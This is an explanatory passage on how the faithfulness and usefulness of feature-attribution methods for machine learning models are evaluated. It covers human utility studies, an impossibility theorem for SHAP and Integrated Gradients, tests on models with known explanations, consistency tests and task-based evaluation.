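*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared a removal score with how much explanations helped people. The study recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed results from 723. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a model's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new images. Some participants also saw a heat map with each of the first five images, but nobody saw one with the new images.

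The researchers divided participants' accuracy after seeing explanations by the accuracy of people who saw none, and combined the three rounds into a utility score. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. There were three tasks: a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, a classifier of two plant families by their leaves, and a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The results for three of the six methods tested, and for a control map that ignored the model, were:

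| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| **Saliency** | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| **Control map** | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, while Saliency and SmoothGrad helped most with the leaves. None of the six methods helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a model's output but not which features of those parts do so. Somebody who learns that a fox's ears affect the output still doesn't know which ear shape leads the model to answer "kit fox".

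The removal score did not predict which methods would help. Its relation to utility was weak and possibly negative, but the study had only six methods per task, too few to measure the relation precisely.

This shows that developers cannot assume a method with a better removal score will help people more. It does not show that the score fails to measure faithfulness, since a faithful map may be too complicated for people to use. High utility does not establish faithfulness either, because this is a proxy task and a false rule can score well on it.

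### The impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Instead of scoring explanations, a researcher might choose a method for its mathematical properties. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, are both complete and linear. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with these two properties can be no better than guessing at some of the questions people use them to answer.

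For example, suppose a model predicts risk from income alone. An applicant who earns €2,000 has a risk of 0.6, and a comparison applicant who earns €4,000 has a risk of 0.4. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Risk might fall steadily between the two incomes, or it might rise to 0.7 at €2,500 before falling to 0.4 at €4,000. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small pay rise would lower the risk.

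Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. If the class of possible models is rich enough, any behaviour of a model as one feature varies near a given case can occur with any attribution for that feature. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. The result also requires some comparison cases from outside the neighbourhood of the given case, which are normally included.

The main theorem follows. Suppose a user wants to test the hypothesis that a pay rise lowers the risk, and rejects it with probability h on seeing an attribution of 0.2. There is a model with this attribution for which the hypothesis is true, and another for which it is false. The user can't distinguish them, so rejects the hypothesis with probability h in both cases. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the hypothesis is true, that the user keeps it, so it is at most 1 − h. Sensitivity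 is the lowest probability, over all models for which it is false, that the user rejects it, so it is at most h. Therefore

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Somebody who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would reach a total of exactly 1.

This worst-case result shows that no rule works for every model in the class, but trained models might be simpler than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time to find out whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the feature, then tried to infer both from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes, sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images.

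More recent evidence also suggests that SHAP is poor at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features. For a linear classifier, SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation of 0.256 with the measured effects. Its estimates of whether each feature pushed the output up or down had a correlation of −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero.

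The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the attributions are informative, and it does not rule out methods that lack either property. It concerns a user who sees the attribution for a single case, so it doesn't show that attributions for many applicants would be useless together. It covers only questions about what would happen if a feature changed, so someone who just wants to assign each feature a share of the gap between one applicant's risk and the average can still use SHAP, provided they don't read the result as advice about what to change.

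### Models with known explanations

The most direct test of an estimator's validity uses models that researchers understand completely. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* tested several estimators this way on logistic regression, which weights features and adds them, and treated the weights as the correct explanation of every answer.

Even when researchers know the whole model, they may have to choose what counts as its correct explanation. In the bank's risk formula, the weight is 0.05 for income and 0.02 for debts, which favours explanation A. If the bank recorded debts in tens of thousands of euros, the model would make the same decisions, but the weight for debts would be 0.20, which favours explanation B. Researchers can put all features on a common scale, but the weights still rank the features the same way for every applicant, even though the main reason for a refusal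 may differ between them. Explanation C is wrong whichever way they choose, so the test works best for catching clear errors.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits what a language model has learned so that researchers know which of two written explanations matches it. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, while one that cites her album sales is not. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would give 50%.

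As with planted defects, a failure is more informative than a success, because a success may not carry over to other models. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues could create correct saliency maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match those for more complex ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly warns that labels of this kind hold only for a particular task and way of altering the model.

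### Consistency tests

Consistency tests do not need a correct explanation, so researchers can run them on the model the bank actually uses. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows a method from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output check whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. It applied several tests to explanations of groups of models with similar accuracy. Explanations failed the faithfulness test in 6% of cases for models of house prices and in 20% to 26% for models of wine quality. They failed a test of whether attributions responded proportionately much more often, in 33% to 51% of cases for house prices and 69% to 70% for wine quality. Whether an explanation method looks sound therefore depends heavily on which consistency test the researcher uses.

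Researchers can also demand consistency where explanations should differ. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models, one that uses missed payments and one that uses postcode. Faithful explanations of the two must differ, so a method that gave the same explanation for both would be consistent but wrong about at least one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses such disagreements to prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A consistency test therefore needs an argument for why the results should agree, and that argument often depends on what the correct explanation is.

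### Success at a stated task

Davis and colleagues compare an explanation to a chart, which designers judge by whether it helps people do something. They recommend giving everyone the same task and the model's answer, but showing the explanation only to a randomly chosen group. In an experiment they cite, Yang and colleagues had people identify trees from pictures of single leaves. People who saw only the model's answer did about as well as the model alone, and people who also saw an explanation did better than both.

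This design needs a correct answer to the task but not a correct explanation. It avoids the problem of replacement values and can show that an explanation helps certain people with a certain task, but the result may not hold for another task, and it can't establish that the explanation is faithful. Davis and colleagues add that finding no significant difference would falsify the claim that the explanation is useful. That conclusion is too strong, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit.

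Once somebody has stated a task precisely, they may also be able to do it without an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a model's output responds to small changes in a feature. If L is the steepest rate at which the output can change, a test that tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ never raises a false alarm. It detects a change in output of at least ε with probability

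1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a detection rate above 90%.

The bank's made-up pairs of applicants who differ only in address are a direct test of this kind, but somebody has to think of testing address first. A good explanation might suggest it, but it is much harder to score how well an explanation prompts questions nobody had thought of than how well it does on a task fixed in advance.
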